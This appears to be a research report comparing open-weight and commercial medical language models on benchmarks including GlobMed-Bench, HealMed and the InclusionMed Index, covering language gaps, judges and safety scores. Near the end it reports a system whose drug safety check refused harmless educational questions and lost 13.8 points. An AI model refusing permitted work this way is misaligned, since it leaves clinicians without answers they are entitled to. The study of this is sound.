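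MedGemma 1.5 did no better than the first version on Medmarks. This fits the update's purpose, since Medmarks tests only text and most of the additions listed in *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) are for scans, tissue slides and chest X-rays. The report also lists better reading of laboratory reports and health records.

### MedGemma 2

Google released MedGemma 2 in December 2026 in two sizes, both built on its general Gemma 4 models. The larger, 26B, has 25.2 billion weights but uses only 3.8 billion of them for each token (Faisal, 2026, *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet*). This makes it fast, but all the weights must still be loaded into memory. The smaller, E4B, can run on a phone.

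The main new feature is tool use. The model can write a database query to fetch a patient's history, or write code that calculates a clinical score on a separate system. Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報) reported Google's own results in *Google推出新一代醫療AI開放模型MedGemma 2 可查病歷、分析醫療影像 手機也能離線執行* (2026). MedAgentBench sets multi-step tasks in patient records, and MedCalc-Bench tests clinical formulas. The figures are percentages.

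| Test | Gemma 4 26B | MedGemma 2 26B | Gemma 4 E4B | MedGemma 2 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | 81.3 | 86.3 | 48.7 | 53.3 |
| MedCalc-Bench Verified | 66.2 | 72.8 | 37.9 | 59.1 |

The small model's 21-point gain on calculations is by far the largest. The gains on MedAgentBench are less certain. The original version of that test has 300 tasks, so 5 points is 15 tasks, and the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, assuming the two results are independent. All four comparisons are with Gemma 4, so they measure what medical training added but not how far MedGemma 2 is behind commercial models.

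Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026), a report in the Spanish medical press, gives the small model's MedQA score as 82.3%, up from 69.1% for its predecessor. This is a big improvement for a phone-sized model, but still about 10 points below the 91.9% that Nananukul and Kejriwal measured for the general-purpose Qwen 3.5 9B. Both models need roughly 18 GB of memory at 16 bits. The gap is approximate because the testers and prompts differed.

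Few phones have 18 GB to spare. 自由時報 reports that Google's compressed version of E4B, which mixes 4-bit and 8-bit weights, needs only 4 to 5 GB. According to Faisal, Google has published no accuracy scores for it. The 4-bit results for Qwen3 30B suggest a modest loss of accuracy, but E4B is smaller and could lose more. A clinic that uses the offline version would have to measure the loss itself.

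Speed is another limit. The compressed model generates 18.2 tokens per second on a Pixel 11 Pro, so a 500-token answer would take about 27 seconds. An answer of GLM 4.7's average length in Medmarks would take two and a half minutes.

### MedHELM and BRIDGE

Stanford's MedHELM covers a wider range of hospital work than Medmarks. Its 37 benchmarks represent a clinician-checked list of 121 tasks, from diagnosis to paperwork. In the published comparison of nine models, the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's commercial o3-mini, both released in January 2025, led with win rates of about 66%.

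That result is weaker than it sounds, because o3-mini was one of OpenAI's smaller models and the comparison did not include o1, which narrowly beat R1 on licensing questions in Tordjman and colleagues' study. R1's 66% win rate is also not comparable to Gemini 3 Pro's 66% in Medmarks, because R1 was compared with eight models from 2024 and early 2025, while Gemini was compared with a field of 71 configurations, many of them small.

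*BRIDGE (Benchmarking Large Language Models for Understanding Real-world Clinical Practice Text)* (2025), from Harvard Medical School, introduced a benchmark that focuses on text from clinical practice. The benchmark has 87 tasks in nine languages and more than a million samples, and by April 2026 its leaderboard covered 107 models. The paper found that open-weight models could perform about as well as commercial ones, and that medical models built on older general models often did worse than newer general models. The MedGemma 27B result in Medmarks follows the same pattern.

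Questions about clinical text depend less on recall than exam questions do, because the text often contains the answer, as when a discharge note gives a drug dose. The passages in the BioASQ contest also contained answers, and small open-weight models came close to commercial ones there. A suite made up largely of such tasks should therefore show a smaller gap than one made up of exam questions.

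According to Warner and colleagues, 14 of MedHELM's 37 benchmarks are private and another 7 require credentials. Private records reduce the risk of contamination, but outsiders can't repeat the tests. Everything in Medmarks is public, so anyone can rerun it, and any developer could have trained on it. *BRIDGE (Benchmarking Large Language Models for Understanding Real-world Clinical Practice Text)* (2025) offers a compromise, with a separate leaderboard limited to the freely accessible datasets.

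The rankings in MedHELM and Medmarks don't contradict each other, since Llama 3.3 is the only model in both. Even successive versions of one suite can give different results. In Sophont's *Medmarks v0.1, a new LLM benchmark suite of medical tasks*, GPT-5.2 led Qwen3 235B, the best open-weight model, by 0.037 on the open-ended part. In the May 2026 version, the same two models were 0.123 apart. By then, Warner and colleagues had dropped two of the eleven models and added three, including Gemini 3 Pro and Baichuan-M3, and they may also have changed some of the tests or judges.

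## Medical questions in languages other than English

Most of the results so far come from questions in English, which makes up much of the text models learn from. Researchers call languages such as Swahili and Zulu low-resource because they have little digital text and few language tools. Two large studies from 2026 asked commercial and open-weight models the same medical questions in several languages. The gap in answer quality is modest in languages such as Spanish and Chinese, but it can be several times as wide in Swahili and Zulu, depending heavily on which open-weight models are tested.

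### GlobMed-Bench

In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 12 commercial and 44 open-weight models on GlobMed-Bench, which has 9,670 questions in each of twelve languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish, Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. The questions come from four sets of exam questions, two of them originally in Spanish, and two sets that test whether a statement follows from a medical text. Anthropic's Claude models translated the questions, and medical experts checked samples. Every model answered each question five times.

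The commercial models scored between 54.60% and 77.25%, and the open-weight models between about 15% and 75%. The open-weight range is wide partly because those models vary in size, from 1.7 billion to 671 billion weights. The last column below is calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Type | All six sets | Four exam sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | commercial | 77.25 | 84.1 |
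| o4-mini | commercial | 77.22 | 81.1 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | commercial | 75.98 | 80.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | commercial | 75.19 | 79.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | open-weight | 74.74 | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open-weight | 74.56 | 80.4 |

The gap is 2.5 points overall and 3.7 points on the exams alone. Both figures are probably too small, because Yang and colleagues ran the GPT-5 models at minimal reasoning effort. In the same study, DeepSeek-R1 scored 5.4 points higher than DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on, which doesn't reason at length. Three Qwen3 models scored 4.7 to 6.1 points higher with reasoning. If GPT-5 also gained 5 points from more reasoning, it would score about 81%, and the overall gap would be about 6 points. This is a rough guess, since one small Phi model did worse with reasoning.

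An average over twelve languages also hides differences in how the models perform in each one. MedNLI, one of the six sets, gives a line from a patient's history and a statement about the patient. The model must decide whether the line supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would score about 33%. The table shows percentage accuracy on MedNLI in seven of the languages. Some of the open-weight figures are averages of three of the five runs, which differed little.

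| Language | o4-mini | GPT-5, minimal | Gemini 2.5 Flash | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89 | 86 | 83 | 87 | 83 |
| Spanish | 88 | 86 | 70 | 86 | 78 |
| Chinese | 85 | 81 | 72 | 82 | 78 |
| Swahili | 79 | 80 | 67 | 73 | 59 |
| Zulu | 68 | 66 | 62 | 65 | 54 |
| Yoruba | 52 | 54 | 59 | 49 | 46 |
| Wolof | 22 | 43 | 47 | 26 | 35 |

The best commercial model leads the best open-weight one by about 2 points in English, 7 in Swahili and 10 in Yoruba. But no commercial model leads in every language. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the best of the five models in Yoruba and the worst in Spanish. The commercial model o4-mini leads the open-weight gpt-oss-120b by only about 3 points in Yoruba and trails it in Wolof, where both score below chance.

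BioNLI, the other inference set, is a poor measure of language ability. Models must decide whether the evidence in a research abstract supports or contradicts a conclusion. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 71% in Yoruba and 50% in English, and the open-weight Qwen2.5 72B scored 71% in Wolof and 65% in English. Neither model is likely to understand Yoruba or Wolof better than English. A model could get such scores by choosing the same answer whenever the text is hard to understand, if that answer happened to be the more common one. BioNLI makes up a sixth of the overall average, which is another reason to prefer the exam figures.

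Reasoning seems to help most in the languages that models handle worst. On MedExpQA, a set of questions from Spain's entrance exam for specialist training, DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.4% in the original Spanish and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 88.6%. R1's advantage grew to 7 points in Swahili and to 16 or 17 points in Zulu, Yoruba and Wolof. On MedNLI, however, R1 scored slightly lower than V3 on average and almost 9 points lower in Swahili.

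### HealMed

A badly translated question can make a model look worse than it is. To reduce this problem, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) had two medical experts review every translated question in *HealMed*. The benchmark has 1,000 questions in each of nine languages, 600 of them with fixed answers. Most of the translations came from the GlobMed project, and the experts changed only 1.8% of the words in Swahili and 1.1% in Zulu.

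The table shows the percentage scores of the best open-weight model and the best commercial model in each language, averaged over the same six types of question as in GlobMed-Bench. The scores are calculated from the published results, and Qwen3-32B refers to the reasoning version.

| Language | Best commercial model | Best open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Claude Opus 4.8, 88.8 | Qwen3-32B, 81.8 | 7.0 |
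| Spanish | Gemini 3 Flash, 88.2 | Qwen3-32B, 81.0 | 7.2 |
| German | o4-mini, 86.4 | Qwen3-32B, 80.7 | 5.8 |
| Portuguese | Gemini 3 Flash, 86.2 | Qwen3-32B, 81.8 | 4.4 |
| Thai | Gemini 3 Flash, 86.2 | Qwen3-32B, 80.0 | 6.2 |
| Japanese | Gemini 3 Flash, 84.8 | Qwen3-32B, 79.6 | 5.2 |
| Chinese | Gemini 3 Flash, 84.6 | Qwen3-32B, 77.1 | 7.4 |
| Swahili | Gemini 3 Flash, 84.8 | Qwen3-32B, 65.6 | 19.2 |
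| Zulu | Gemini 3 Flash, 80.9 | Gemma 3 27B, 49.8 | 31.1 |

With 600 questions per language, the differences among the first seven gaps could easily be chance, but the gaps in Swahili and Zulu are far too large for that. Translation errors don't explain them either. When experts revised the translations, scores on a single set of questions shifted by an average of 3.8 points in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, sometimes up and sometimes down. A language's category also predicts little by itself. *HealMed* classes Thai with Swahili and Zulu as lower-resource, yet models did about as well in Thai as in Japanese.

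All the open-weight models came out between September 2024 and May 2025, while four of the five commercial ones date from December 2025 or later. OpenAI released the fifth, o4-mini, in April 2025, less than two weeks before Qwen3-32B and a month after Gemma 3 27B. It led Qwen3-32B by 5.7 points in English and 16.8 in Swahili, and Gemma 3 27B by 27.8 points in Zulu, so there were wide gaps even between models of about the same age.

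The choice of open-weight models matters more. *HealMed* left out gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1, the two strongest open-weight models in GlobMed-Bench. In GlobMed-Bench, o4-mini led gpt-oss-120b by about 3 points on MedNLI in Zulu, but it led the best open-weight model in *HealMed* by 19. A clinic that can run gpt-oss-120b probably faces a gap in Zulu much smaller than 31 points.

Some of the wrong answers in Zulu probably came from failing to follow the answer format. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B averaged less than 5% on the four exams, far below guessing. The prompts, written in the language of the question, asked for a single letter, and the models could write at most 32 tokens. A model that reads Zulu poorly may not understand even the instruction. The token limit also left models such as DeepSeek-V3 no room to work through a question. It evidently did not restrict o4-mini's hidden reasoning,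 since o4-mini scored above 90% on several of the exams.

### Free-text answers

Ten models wrote free-text answers to the other 400 questions in *HealMed*, and GPT-5.5 graded each answer from 1 to 5 on completeness, agreement with a reference answer, and three aspects of clinical quality. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 in the higher-resource languages and 4.35 in the lower-resource ones. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.93 in both groups.

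All eight open-weight models scored lower in the lower-resource languages. Scores fell by about 0.4 points for Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek-V3, 1.20 for Qwen3-32B, 1.35 for Qwen2.5 72B and 1.38 for the small medical model MediPhi. Most of the loss came from Swahili and Zulu. Across all ten models, scores averaged 0.94 points lower in Swahili than in English and 1.26 lower in Zulu, but only 0.36 lower in Thai.

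DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than GPT-5.4 in English, averaging 4.31 to GPT-5.4's 4.10, but lower in Zulu, with 3.33 to GPT-5.4's 4.23. GPT-5.4's English score may be low because the prompt asked for answers without explanations, and a model that follows this instruction closely can lose points for completeness.

Much of the trouble in Swahili and Zulu was with language. The judge found wrong or misleading medical terms in 50% of Swahili answers and 64% of Zulu answers, and 31% of the Zulu answers were in the wrong language or mixed languages confusingly. These errors can make an answer unhelpful to a patient even if the model has the relevant medical knowledge. The judge rated 22.5% of the Zulu answers as potentially harmful.

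The judge is a weak point in this part of the study. Chen and colleagues compared its grades with those of medical experts in three languages, using 45 answers in each. Agreement was good in Thai (0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect), moderate in Chinese (0.56) and very poor in Japanese (0.11). They did not make this comparison in Swahili or Zulu, where the gaps are widest. The judge also comes from the same company as GPT-5.4, though a preference for that company's models would not by itself explain why DeepSeek-V3 led in English and trailed in Zulu.

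In a small extra test, Yang and colleagues gave 30 HealthBench conversations in six languages to Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, and two medical experts scored each non-English reply. Differences between languages persisted, but 30 conversations are too few to measure the gap precisely.

### Spanish, Portuguese and Chinese

Two of the exam sets, HeadQA and MedExpQA, come from Spanish exams, but *HealMed* started from English versions of the questions. Its Spanish text is therefore a machine translation that experts revised, as in the other languages. In Spanish, the best commercial model scored 97.3% on HeadQA and the best open-weight model scored 92.0%. On MedExpQA, the scores were 93.3% and 89.3%. Each set has 75 questions, so the gaps were four questions on HeadQA and three on MedExpQA. In Portuguese, they were two questions on HeadQA and three on MedExpQA. The best open-weight model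 was Qwen3-32B each time, which is far smaller than the largest open-weight models.

Many of the leading open-weight models come from China, and Yang and colleagues note that models developed there did particularly well in Chinese. In *HealMed*, these models had an advantage in Chinese over other open-weight models, but not over commercial ones. DeepSeek-V3 scored about 1 point lower than Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in English and 7 points higher in Chinese. On the questions with fixed answers, all five commercial models outscored every open-weight model in Chinese. On the free-text questions, the best open-weight model in Chinese, Qwen2.5 72B, scored 4.14, compared with 4.57 for GPT-5.4.

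Even among open-weight models, Chinese models don't always do better in Chinese. The American gpt-oss-120b scored higher in Chinese than DeepSeek-R1 on both MedNLI (82% against 78%) and MedExpQA (86.4% against 85.0%). However, all these questions are translations, so they don't test knowledge of Chinese guidelines, drugs or hospital practice, where Chinese models could have a larger advantage.

### Possible causes

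In *CLINIC*, Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models in 15 languages for faults such as false statements, bias and leaks of private information. The commercial models did best overall, and performance generally fell from high-resource to low-resource languages. *CLINIC* suggests that the differences between models may be due to scale, the coverage of the training data, and the focus of alignment (the training that shapes how a model behaves), but the study did not test these explanations separately.

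Model size alone can't explain why some models lose more accuracy than others in lower-resource languages. In *HealMed*, Qwen2.5 72B and Gemma 3 27B had almost the same average accuracy, 65.0% and 65.3%. But Qwen2.5 scored 26.8 points lower in the lower-resource languages than in the higher-resource ones, while Gemma, with less than half as many weights, scored 9.7 points lower. A more plausible reason is that the two models saw different amounts of Swahili and Zulu in training, though confirming this would require data from their makers.

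Some results from *CLINIC* also fit the training-data hypothesis. In one test, a risk factor is added to the question with an instruction to disregard it, and the answer is scored for similarity to the original one. Similarity fell from 0.781 in high-resource languages to 0.743 in low-resource languages for GPT-4o-mini, and from 0.749 to 0.680 for DeepSeek-R1. Results from another test fit the alignment hypothesis better. The models were asked about drugs approved in 2025, too recent for them to know, and were instructed to decline if they did not recognize the drug. The three commercial models declined at least 89% of the time in every group of languages. DeepSeek-R1 declined 69% to 76% of the time, and least often in high-resource languages, so unfamiliar language can't be the cause of its lower rate.

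Yang and colleagues propose another mechanism, that a model's tokenizer may cut words in a low-resource language into many small fragments, which makes their meaning harder to learn. They also point out that medical text in these languages is especially scarce.

Reading a language and reasoning in it may be separate abilities. Chen and colleagues examined the visible reasoning of HuatuoGPT-o1 72B, an open-weight medical model. The model reasoned in Chinese about all 15 Chinese questions, but in English about all 7 Thai questions for which it showed its reasoning. It still did about as well in Thai as in Japanese on the questions with fixed answers. A model might therefore apply medical knowledge learned in English to questions in another language, provided it can understand and write that language.

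General medical training doesn't reliably raise scores. In GlobMed-Bench, MedGemma 27B scored 6 points higher than the Gemma model it was built from, but some other medical models scored more than 20 points lower than the models they were built from. Training in the languages themselves worked much better. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on medical material in all twelve languages, and its average score rose from 43.8% to 62.2%, with especially large gains in the low-resource languages. Some of that gain probably comes from practice, because the training material included questions from the same sources as the test. The team can't release the improved model's weights because some of the training data is restricted.

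## Clinicians' questions in late 2026

A gap in answer quality probably matters more for doctors than it did for the members of the public in the Oxford trial. OpenAI's HealthBench Professional tests answers to questions from clinicians. In November 2026, the InclusionMed Collaboration combined it with four other tests and ran 22 recent models on all five.

### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI published this benchmark in April 2026, about a year after the original HealthBench. According to Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, OpenAI started with 15,079 conversations by physicians in 50 countries and cut them to 525. Clinicians ask for advice about a patient, help with a document or help with research. In some conversations, the clinician tries to draw out a bad answer, which is called red teaming. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scores the answers.

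Physicians also wrote their own answers, which scored 43.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1%, and ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for doctors, scored 59.0%. Under a rubric, answers earn points for covering many items, and a busy doctor may write down only the two or three that matter most, so the lower score doesn't mean that the physicians knew less than the models.

Scores also depend on how the tester runs the benchmark. In 115 of the 525 conversations, the clinician asks a follow-up question, such as a request to put the previous answer in a table. Cruz and Rey-Blanco found that some test software sent only the last message to the system being tested. When they gave their own system the whole conversation, its score rose by 5.0 points with one judge and 6.3 with another. Their final version scored 62.7% with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 65.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Differences this large could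 hide or double a gap between two models.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system combines Google's Gemini models with 14 medical tools, a final safety check, and a component that sends each question to a suitable specialist prompt. They credit this design for the system's 14.6-point lead over GPT-5.4, but some of the lead may come from Gemini itself, since the two systems use different models. Still, a hospital could build similar software around an open-weight model, so a gap between models tested on their own would not necessarily appear in finished products.

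### The length adjustment

As on the original HealthBench, OpenAI adjusts scores for the length of the reply. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the rule, which works out as

adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (characters in the reply − 2,000) / 500

Suppose a rubric has 40 positive points. A 3,500-character reply earns 26 of them, or 65%. It is 1,500 characters over the limit, so it loses 3 × 1.47 = 4.4 percentage points and scores 60.6%. A 1,500-character reply earns only 25 points, or 62.5%, but it gains 1.5 percentage points for being under the limit and scores higher, at 64.0%.

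The length penalty is mild. In this example, another 500 characters deduct the equivalent of 0.6 rubric points, so an extra paragraph still raises the score if it meets even one small criterion. The penalty mostly affects replies with text that meets no criteria. It is also too small to create a large gap between models. Length alone would produce a 10-point difference only if one model's replies were about 3,400 characters longer than the other's. The original HealthBench has a steeper penalty of 2.99 points per 500 characters.

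### How InclusionMed chose its tests

*InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) began with 388 medical benchmarks published between May 2023 and September 2026. A language model extracted the details of each, and researchers reviewed them against six criteria, including the quality of the reference answers and the risk of contamination. The team excluded benchmarks generated entirely by AI. Only 104 of the 388 included enough material for outsiders to rerun them.

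Eight benchmarks passed the review. The team ran the same eight models on each, from GPT-6 Astra down to the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.8 27B. It dropped a benchmark as saturated if the three best models all scored at least 85%. It also dropped any benchmark that hardly separated the models, meaning that the standard deviation of the eight scores was 4 points or less.

Three knowledge tests were saturated: XLingHealth (health questions in several languages), NEJMQA-Exams (medical board questions) and PubHealthBench (UK public health guidance). The original HealthBench did not meet the second criterion. Eight scores with a standard deviation of 4 typically span about 11 points from best to worst, so HealthBench can still be used to distinguish weak models from strong ones. It is less useful for ranking the leaders, several of which also tied on its mental-health conversations.

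When an audit drops benchmarks because models score alike on them, the measured gap will look larger than it would across all eight. The near-ties on the dropped benchmarks suggest that the choice of model now makes little difference for routine medical knowledge in a familiar format.

Four public benchmarks remained, and the team added one of its own.

| Benchmark | Cases | Task | How a model scores |
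|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 525 | answer a clinician's question | rubric points, adjusted for length |
| InclusionMed-DxFiles | 312 | diagnose a difficult case | correct main diagnosis and no unsupported ones |
| PhysicianBench | 100 | carry out a clinician's instructions in a simulated records system | all checkpoints passed |
| ALE-CLI, health and medicine part | 22 | do computing work for medical research | partial credit |
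| CHI-Bench | 75 | handle US insurance approvals and care management | all checks passed |

Each benchmark counts for a fifth of the InclusionMed Index, regardless of its size, so each of the 22 computing tasks counts as much as 24 clinicians' questions. None of the five benchmarks tests advice to patients or medical knowledge on its own.

DxFiles is private, but the team adapted its cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* records that most diagnostic benchmarks use. They removed the final diagnosis and wording that revealed it, but a model could still have memorized the original articles.

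### The index

The table shows 12 of the 22 models. "Reasoning" is the average of HealthBench Professional and DxFiles, and "agency" is the average of the other three benchmarks. For models without a published total, the first column comes from the published subscores. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, averaged 49.3 on the four benchmarks of clinical and research work and 21.3 on CHI-Bench, so its index score is (4 × 49.3 + 21.3) / 5 = 43.7.

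| Model | Type | Index | Reasoning | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | commercial | 49.1 | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | commercial | 48.9 | 55.4 | 44.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | commercial | 48.9 | 53.3 | 46.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | commercial | 45.1 | 58.7 | 36.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | commercial | 44.5 | 58.3 | 35.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | open-weight | 43.7 | 45.4 | 42.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | commercial | 42.9 | 51.0 | 37.5 |
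| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open-weight | 42.8 | 49.7 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | unconfirmed | 40.3 | 42.7 | 38.7 |
| Kimi K3 | open-weight | 37.9 | 43.9 | 33.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | open-weight | 36.1 | 41.7 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | open-weight | 27.8 | 30.4 | 25.9 |

*InclusionMed* doesn't label its models as open-weight or commercial. Qwen3.8 Max is probably commercial, since Alibaba sold its predecessor, Qwen3-Max, only as a service. Its status doesn't affect the overall gap, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro both score higher than it does.

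Gemini 4 Argon leads DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 5.4 points. The gap is 9.0 points in reasoning, where Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best open-weight model, and 3.5 in agency. On CHI-Bench it is only 1.3 points, or about one case in 75, but even the best models complete only a quarter of the cases.

The reasoning score combines two benchmarks, HealthBench Professional and DxFiles, whose results can be separated approximately. The paper breaks HealthBench Professional down by type of task. Weighting those results by the likely number of tasks of each type gives about 64% for GPT-6 Astra, 61% for Claude Opus 5.5, 56% for both Gemini 4 Argon and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 49% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On clinicians' questions, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore around 8 points behind GPT-6 Astra and level with Google's best model. Both open-weight models also beat the physicians' score of 43.7%. On DxFiles,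 the same method gives about 53% for GPT-6 Astra and about 43% for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

An OpenAI model graded the answers in both reasoning benchmarks, and on DxFiles the judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the models tested. OpenAI's models lead in reasoning but fall behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in agency, where programs do part of the checking. Self-preference or a real difference in skill could explain this pattern, and the results can't separate the two.

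Two other choices may have affected the gap. The team ran the two Qwen models at very high reasoning effort and the other 20 at high effort, so some commercial models could probably have done better at a higher setting. On the two benchmarks that need a command-line agent, the GPT models ran in OpenAI's own software and the Gemini models in Google's. The open-weight models ran in Claude Code, which may have put them at a disadvantage because Anthropic built it for Claude.

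### Working in patient records

PhysicianBench tests whether a model can act on a clinician's request. To complete a case, the model must pass every checkpoint, and cases have an average of almost seven. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 62 of the 100 cases and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed 41 and GPT-6.1 Sol completed 40.

On average, the three best open-weight models (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Kimi K3) failed 15% of the checkpoints for clinical reasoning, close to the 13% for the six commercial models in the table. The gaps were wider for documentation (27% against 14%) and for finding data in the record (12% against 4%). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed fewer reasoning checkpoints than Claude Opus 5.5 (11.2% against 12.6%) but more than twice as many for documentation.

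In this setting, the open-weight models lag more in finishing tasks than in clinical judgement. A hospital could catch some of the unfinished work with software that checks whether a note is complete, but it would need a doctor's review to catch poor clinical reasoning.

### Where the points are lost

The InclusionMed team sorted the rubric criteria in HealthBench Professional by what they assess. The next table averages the pass rates of the same six commercial and three open-weight models. The averages were calculated for this report from the models' individual results, since the paper doesn't group models this way. The last column compares only the best commercial model with the best open-weight model on each criterion. All figures are percentages or percentage points, without the length adjustment.

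| Criterion | Commercial average | Open-weight average | Difference | Best against best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical safety | 77.4 | 62.9 | 14.5 | 13.9 |
| Communication | 79.3 | 69.6 | 9.7 | 5.6 |
| Asking for missing information | 68.6 | 60.7 | 7.9 | 9.1 |
| Fitting the advice to local context and resources | 80.6 | 73.6 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Medical accuracy | 74.5 | 67.9 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Practical usefulness | 80.9 | 78.6 | 2.3 | 9.0 |
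| Instruction following | 72.3 | 70.1 | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| Completeness | 76.2 | 74.2 | 2.0 | 9.6 |

Open-weight and commercial models differ by about 2 points on instruction following, 7 on medical accuracy and 14 on medical safety. These figures exclude Qwen3.8 Max, but including it changes them little. Counting it as open-weight gives the same differences, and counting it as commercial gives 2, 5 and 13 points.

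The difference in instruction following is small partly because Grok 4.7 scored only 64.7%, below all three open-weight models. Without Grok, the difference rises to 3.7 points. The best commercial model leads the best open-weight one by 5.3 points in instruction following, not much less than on accuracy. Safety stands out whichever way one compares the models.

Instruction following matters little to the total score because few criteria test it. About 52% of the criteria and checkpoints across InclusionMed's benchmarks concern medical accuracy, 9% medical safety and 9% collecting or clarifying information. Communication and instruction following together make up less than 4%. When these shares are multiplied by the differences in the table, accuracy accounts for a little over half of the overall difference, safety for about a fifth, collecting or clarifying information for about a tenth,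 and instruction following for around 1%. These estimates are rough because the calculation leaves out how many points each criterion carries and is based on the assumption that HealthBench Professional has the same mix of criteria as the whole set.

Among the leading open-weight models, failure to follow instructions explains very little of the gap with commercial models on clinicians' questions. Small medical models, however, often lose points because their answers are unreadable.

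### Safety, ethics and psychiatry

A low accuracy score could mean that a model lacks medical knowledge or that it has the knowledge but fails to apply it. The same team sorted the questions by the main skill they require, and the results favour the second explanation. The table gives averages for the same two groups of models as percentages, this time adjusted for length.

| Main skill | Commercial | Open-weight | Difference |
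|---|---|---|---|
| Medical understanding | 62.0 | 60.3 | 1.7 |
| Evidence-based medicine | 60.4 | 58.3 | 2.1 |
| Patient communication | 72.7 | 67.5 | 5.2 |
| Clinical decision-making | 58.3 | 52.5 | 5.8 |
| Medical calculation | 51.0 | 43.3 | 7.6 |
| Safety and ethics | 55.0 | 28.3 | 26.6 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 63.5% on medical understanding, a percentage point below the best commercial model. It scored 36.4% on safety and ethics, while GPT-6 Astra scored 62.5%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 21.0%, the lowest of the ten models in this breakdown.

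The gap is also wider on treatment questions than on diagnostic ones. The open-weight models were 13 points behind the commercial models on planning and carrying out treatment, and 5 points behind on assessment and diagnosis. Treatment advice can harm a patient even when the diagnosis is right, for instance by overlooking a reason to avoid a drug.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco describe a clinician who asks for a translation of patient advice that recommends loperamide for diarrhoea and paracetamol for a fever of 38.5 °C. Loperamide can be dangerous when diarrhoea comes with a fever, because the cause may be an infection. A model that translates the text faithfully follows its instructions but passes on harmful advice. It would be better for the model to translate the text and add a warning in the patient's language, or to decline to translate it as it stands.

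Extra caution can make a system's answers worse. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco applied their drug safety check to every kind of task, their system began refusing educational questions that merely mentioned a drug, and its score fell by 13.8 points on a sample of 50.

The gap is even wider in psychiatry, where the commercial models averaged 61.0% and the open-weight models 32.9%. GPT-6 Astra scored 70.2%, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 43.3%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 30.0% and Kimi K3 25.4%. The five benchmarks together contain at most 64 psychiatry tasks, so each model's score could be off by about 10 points. Even so, chance alone is unlikely to explain why all three open-weight models scored below every commercial one.

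These results contrast with those on ordinary mental-health conversations from the original HealthBench, where Kimi K3 was within 6 points of the best commercial model. Red teaming may partly explain the difference, since clinicians trying to provoke a bad answer can easily do so with questions about self-harm or sedatives. The benchmark labels the red-teaming conversations, but the paper doesn't report separate scores for them.

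### Could blocked answers explain the difference?

Companies that host a model often screen requests with a filter, and a blocked request returns an error instead of an answer. On HealthBench Professional, the InclusionMed team retried failed requests up to ten times before counting them as failures. Questions about suicide or overdose seem especially likely to trigger a filter. If filters on the hosted services blocked many of these questions, they would partly explain the open-weight models' low scores. A hospital that ran the same weights on its own computers could then leave out the filter and get better answers.

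The team defined a refusal rate to count these failures, which also include technical errors, but the paper does not report it. Other results allow an indirect test of the idea.

Suppose DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would have scored 50% on safety and ethics without any blocks, close to the median of the ten models. The filter would have had to block 58% of those questions to lower the score to 21%. The five benchmarks contain 107 safety and ethics tasks, and if nearly all of them belong to HealthBench Professional, that means about 60 blocked questions, or 12% of the benchmark. Blocked questions would also fail the criteria for instruction following. If those criteria are spread evenly across the questions, DeepSeek's 71% pass rate for instruction following would have been about 80% without the blocks, higher than any model achieved. Blocks are therefore unlikely to explain the whole deficit, but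 they could explain part of it.

The Kimi models did not refuse any questions in the mental-health study by Flathers and colleagues, but those questions were milder than the ones used in red teaming. Artificial Analysis retries failed requests up to 30 times and reports that blocks on commercial models do not materially affect its scores.

Harmful answers could produce the same low scores even if no answers were blocked. A blocked answer scores zero, but an answer with serious faults can score below zero. If half of a model's answers scored 60% and the other half −18%, its average would be 21%, the same as DeepSeek's.

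Filters can also lower the scores of commercial models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that testers who used Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface got no answer when the filter flagged a request. They could send the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure. Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its general index.

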